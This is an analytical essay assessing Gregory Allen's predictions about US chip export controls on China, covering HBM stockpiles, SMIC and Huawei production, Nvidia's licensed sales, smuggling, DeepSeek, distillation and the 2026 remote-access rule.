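The last two target shell companies. All eight make it harder for a seller to claim it did not know where its equipment was going. Allen welcomed them but found it "disheartening" that BIS had taken two years to add them. They depend on what a seller can find out, and Rhodium Group notes that foreign companies face obstacles when they try to inspect factories in China.

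A company that is unsure about a sale can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. Allen objects that these opinions are rarely public and that BIS generally writes them without involving the other departments that debate the rules. BIS might state in an opinion that a factory does not make advanced chips, and so allow sales that would otherwise need a licence. Industry sources told Allen that such opinions had greatly expanded legal exports of equipment to China in recent years, though outsiders cannot check this without seeing the opinions.

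Allen supports his point with a line from BIS inviting industry to suggest equipment to exclude from an end-use control, but this is weak evidence because the line concerns public comments on the rule. The warning sign about connected factories supports him much better. If a factory for older chips has a bridge or tunnel to an advanced one, BIS treats the two as a single advanced facility unless it rules otherwise in an advisory opinion. One unpublished letter can therefore determine whether a large factory may keep buying US equipment.

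### China's purchases and its own toolmakers

Chinese customs data give some idea of what allied controls can do. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography systems imported into China rose by more than 200 percent between early 2022 and early 2024, while ASML's average price worldwide, excluding EUV machines, rose by only about 20 percent. Most of the difference came from China buying more advanced machines. The trend levelled off during 2024, after the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, and Rhodium Group thinks those controls may be part of the reason. Chinese buyers had also stocked up by then, so the data cannot show how much the controls contributed.

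Meanwhile, China's own toolmakers were growing quickly. Combined sales at the five largest publicly traded makers of front-end equipment grew at an annual rate of 30 percent or more in each of the nine quarters before the new rules, and Naura's revenue passed $1 billion in two of the last four quarters. But Rhodium Group judged that Naura and AMEC were still well behind the best foreign companies in etching and deposition, and that Chinese makers of inspection and measuring equipment had barely started. The alignment instruments that SMIC needs for multipatterning are in the inspection and measuring category, so in 2024 China still had to get the best ones from abroad.

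## What did Allen expect for China's AI computing power, and what has happened since?

Allen expected export controls to keep China short of AI chips, and the shortage to hurt more each year as AI models needed more computing power. The shortage has lasted. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei's chips will supply less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. But Chinese models have stayed close to US ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi was the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download.

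### Had the earlier controls worked?

In his December 2024 report for CSIS, Allen argued that the 2022 and 2023 controls had serious flaws but had still held China back. His clearest evidence was the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022. The controls did not stop SMIC from making them, although BIS undersecretary Alan Estevez had claimed they would, but they did slow its growth. SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, and Allen wrote that it was stuck in the low tens of thousands.

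The shortfall is probably smaller than that target suggests. Allen later put the capacity of SMIC's two most advanced plants at 85,000 wafers a month, so SMIC would have needed several more plants to reach hundreds of thousands.

Allen also asked whether the controls had hurt Chinese AI. He quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of DeepSeek, then China's leading AI developer, who said that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. Jack Clark, who co-founded the US company Anthropic, thought that only limited access to computing power kept DeepSeek from matching the leading Western labs. These statements are good evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips, but they don't show how far the controls had set it back.

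Nvidia has consistently opposed the controls. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, warned that they risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". Epoch AI describes how this could happen. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips run more of their work on Huawei's, which exposes faults in Huawei's software. As Huawei fixes them, its chips become more attractive.

Huawei's spending fits Teter's warning. The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts the company's purchases of chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. One reply is that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began. Allen notes, for example, that by 2020 the Communist Party had already ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology within three years. Beijing would probably have supported Huawei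 anyway, but the controls also gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to buy from Huawei.

### DeepSeek as evidence

In January 2025, less than six weeks after Allen's report, DeepSeek released its R1 model. Many commentators took its success as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained an earlier model, V3, using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek made clear that this figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

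Allen responded in March 2025 with CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He blamed the first set of controls, which had let Nvidia sell the H800 in China for a year. US officials had assumed that Nvidia would need several years to design a chip that met the new limits. They did not know that Nvidia could turn a finished A100 into an A800 by blowing tiny fuses inside the chip to slow its links to other chips. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023.

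The legal scholar Angela Zhang drew a different lesson, that the shortage of chips had pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. Allen accepts that it influenced which techniques DeepSeek worked on, but he makes three objections:

- US and Chinese companies were all pursuing efficiency before the controls, because it saves money.
- The argument ignores how much further China might have got with more chips. Liang himself said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results.
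- Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so chips that it did not sell to China went to other customers, mostly in the United States.

The third objection is the strongest because it does not depend on guessing what China would have done. Allen thinks it "entirely possible" that China would have led in AI without the controls, but he cannot test this.

When DeepSeek became popular, it suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it far more likely that it had run out of computing power. A company can train a good model on a modest number of chips and still not have enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use it.

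### What the delay cost

Allen's main criticism of the December 2024 package was that it came too late. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that Washington was likely to restrict HBM, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August, but BIS didn't publish the rule until four months later. (In March 2025, Allen instead dated the leak of the planned restrictions to a Bloomberg report in August.)

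Later estimates by Patel and colleagues support Allen. They calculated that China stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million, more than half of the stockpile, in the four weeks between the rule's publication and the compliance deadline. BIS could have prevented those sales by requiring immediate compliance with the HBM control, even if it could not prevent leaks.

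These numbers come from a firm that wants tighter controls. Epoch AI also uses the 13 million figure, but probably took it from SemiAnalysis. Allen's industry sources gave a vaguer but consistent estimate that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year of planned production.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo justified taking time by saying she had to make sure that China could not buy the same goods from Japan, South Korea or Europe. This is a weak defence of the delay on HBM, because BIS used its own foreign direct product rule to reach the South Korean suppliers Samsung and SK Hynix.

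Huawei also stockpiled processors. It used shell companies to have TSMC make dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for its Ascend chips. Government officials told Allen that Huawei got more than 2 million dies this way, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. Each Ascend 910C chip needs two dies, and Allen's sources said that about a quarter of the chips failed during packaging. The dies are therefore enough for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million working chips.

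The United States ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping AI chips to China, and a January 2025 rule limited advanced production to approved customers. By then Huawei already had the dies and the high-bandwidth memory to go with them. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026, so the delay in imposing controls gave Huawei about two more years of foreign memory.

### Nvidia's sales and the antitrust case

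Allen thought the new rules would help Nvidia in one respect, because it could keep selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, while its Chinese rivals lost their supply of foreign memory. He expected Nvidia to keep a significant performance advantage. But he thought China's antitrust investigation of Nvidia, announced a week after the rules, would matter more. He called the investigation thinly veiled retaliation and warned that Nvidia might have to pay massive fines, sell part of its business or leave China.

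Patel and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States banned the H20 and then indicated that it would license the chip. President Trump later agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). From January 2026, officials reviewed H200 applications individually and approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

Beijing then restricted imports, which caused part of China's current shortage. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power. The chips in Hong Kong therefore have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production.

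Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about 2 percent of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips to China. She gave no reason. The halt also covers any licensed sales of the H20, which is a Hopper chip too.

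The antitrust case has moved slowly. In September 2025, during trade talks with Washington, Chinese regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*). One condition required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms. Nvidia says the finding concerns its compliance with US export controls, which forced it to sell China weaker chips.

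Caixin Global's *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal* (2025) puts the maximum fine at 10 percent of the previous year's revenue, and notes that regulators calculated an earlier fine against Qualcomm from its sales in China. Nvidia earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so a fine calculated the same way could have reached $1.7 billion. On December 3, 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US for China's Mellanox* reported that the regulator had still not announced its final findings.

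Allen was right that Beijing would put Nvidia's Chinese business at risk, but import limits have done more damage than the antitrust investigation. He also thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that Washington would lift its chip controls in exchange for an end to the investigation. Washington did relax the controls for the H200, but the investigation remains open.

### How much did smuggling add?

Allen considered chip smuggling a serious problem, but had seen no report of it on the scale that the next generation of AI data centres would need. The Information had found at least eight smuggling networks, each handling deals worth more than $100 million. At $30,000 a chip, eight deals of $100 million would buy about 27,000 chips, though the smuggled total could be several times higher because $100 million was the minimum for each network. The US company xAI already had 100,000 chips in one data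 centre and hoped to exceed a million.

He also pointed to Nvidia's revenue from Singapore, which rose from less than $1 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024. He doubted that Singapore had enough spare electricity to run so many chips. His March 2025 report gives a simpler explanation, which is that most of the chips were billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere. Singapore was the billing address for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue but the destination for only 2 percent. This does not rule out smuggling, but it makes the revenue growth weaker evidence of smuggling than Allen first suggested.

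Allen saw little financial reason for sellers to prevent smuggling, since they are paid in full before the chips disappear. The largest fine BIS had ever imposed was $300 million, while the Chinese market was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Prosecutors have since become more active. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025, and Taiwan indicted an Nvidia manager in 2026 over chips smuggled to China, according to *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026).

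### SMIC's and Huawei's production

Allen predicted that China might remain stuck for many years at "low-yield, low-volume" production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips. By March 2025 he was less confident that volume would stay low. SMIC was then making 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, but only about 16 of the roughly 80 Ascend dies on each wafer (20 percent) worked fully.

A shortage of US machines for etching, deposition and inspection had limited production. Industry sources told Allen that SMIC had now obtained such machines from two other Chinese chipmakers and a Huawei plant. The two chipmakers had bought theirs legally by promising to make only older chips. SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At the same yield, that would give 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Allen thought SMIC was unlikely to use all its capacity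 for AI chips, because Huawei also needed it for phones and other products.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this conservative. If they are right, Allen's original prediction was too pessimistic about volume. But he was right about the technology. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the 5- to 7-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best process.

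The yield is harder to judge. The *Financial Times* reported 40 percent in February 2025, but Allen's sources said the true figure was still 20 percent. Huawei has since cut the area of each die from about 665 to 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more working dies from each wafer, which suggests that yield was still a problem.

Memory now limits Huawei more than SMIC does. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025. They expected fewer in 2026, because domestic HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI instead estimates that production will rise to about 1.5 million:

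| Chip | Memory | Estimated production in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The two forecasts are close on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. They differ mainly because Huawei began making a chip, the 950PR, that apparently doesn't use HBM. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but this matters less for its intended job, processing a user's prompt before the model starts to answer. Allen had written that all advanced AI chips needed HBM. Huawei has partly avoided that need by making a less versatile chip. The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may also be too high, because CXMT was still struggling to produce the necessary memory in late 2026.

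Allen's prediction that Nvidia would stay ahead has held up well. Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as many calculations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950. The gap is smaller per dollar. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them in a single system. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's, and when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers and went back to Nvidia.

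Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei produces in 2026 to have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia's. These figures count only calculating speed, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap larger.

### Why are Chinese models so close?

In December 2024, Allen thought China might fall behind because leading AI companies were about to need ten times as many chips. Three months later, he thought it was unrealistic to hope for a US lead of more than "a year or two", no matter how strict the controls were. He judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024, which put China roughly half a year behind.

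Raschka's three-month estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it is not directly comparable with Allen's judgement. It also leaves out models that US companies have not released. Still, it does not suggest that the gap between public models has grown.

A developer with far fewer chips can be only months behind because AI computing power and algorithms improve so quickly. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power available for AI was growing 4.6-fold a year, while better algorithms made each unit of it three times as useful each year, for a combined growth of 13.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with the same algorithms but one twenty-fifth of the computing power, roughly Huawei's position relative to Nvidia, would be about 15 months behind. A three-month lag corresponds to only about a twofold disadvantage. These growth rates may have changed since 2025, and benchmark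 scores depend on more than computing power, but the difference between these lags suggests that Chinese developers rely on much more than Huawei's chips.

Chinese companies still have Nvidia chips. They bought some legally, either before the rules changed or under later licences, and got others from smugglers. Stan reports that Chinese companies were still training their leading models on Nvidia hardware in December 2026.

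Better algorithms help Chinese companies do more with the chips they have, but this advantage is hard to keep. DeepSeek published nearly all of its methods, and US companies can apply them to far more hardware. Allen therefore thought DeepSeek's discoveries might help US companies more than Chinese ones.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, lets a developer benefit from computing power that someone else paid for. Allen thought the evidence that DeepSeek had done this was quite strong, because its early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling US models on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official as saying Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed.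 Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Patel and colleagues write that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models in the United States on a US company's cloud service. Renting gave Chinese developers access to chips they could not import, but the US government could cut off that access.

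It began to do so on November 19, 2026, with a rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot, the company behind China's best open-weight model, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented computing power entirely. The rule had been in force for only two weeks when Raschka made his estimate, so the three-month gap reflects a period when Chinese developers could still rent freely.
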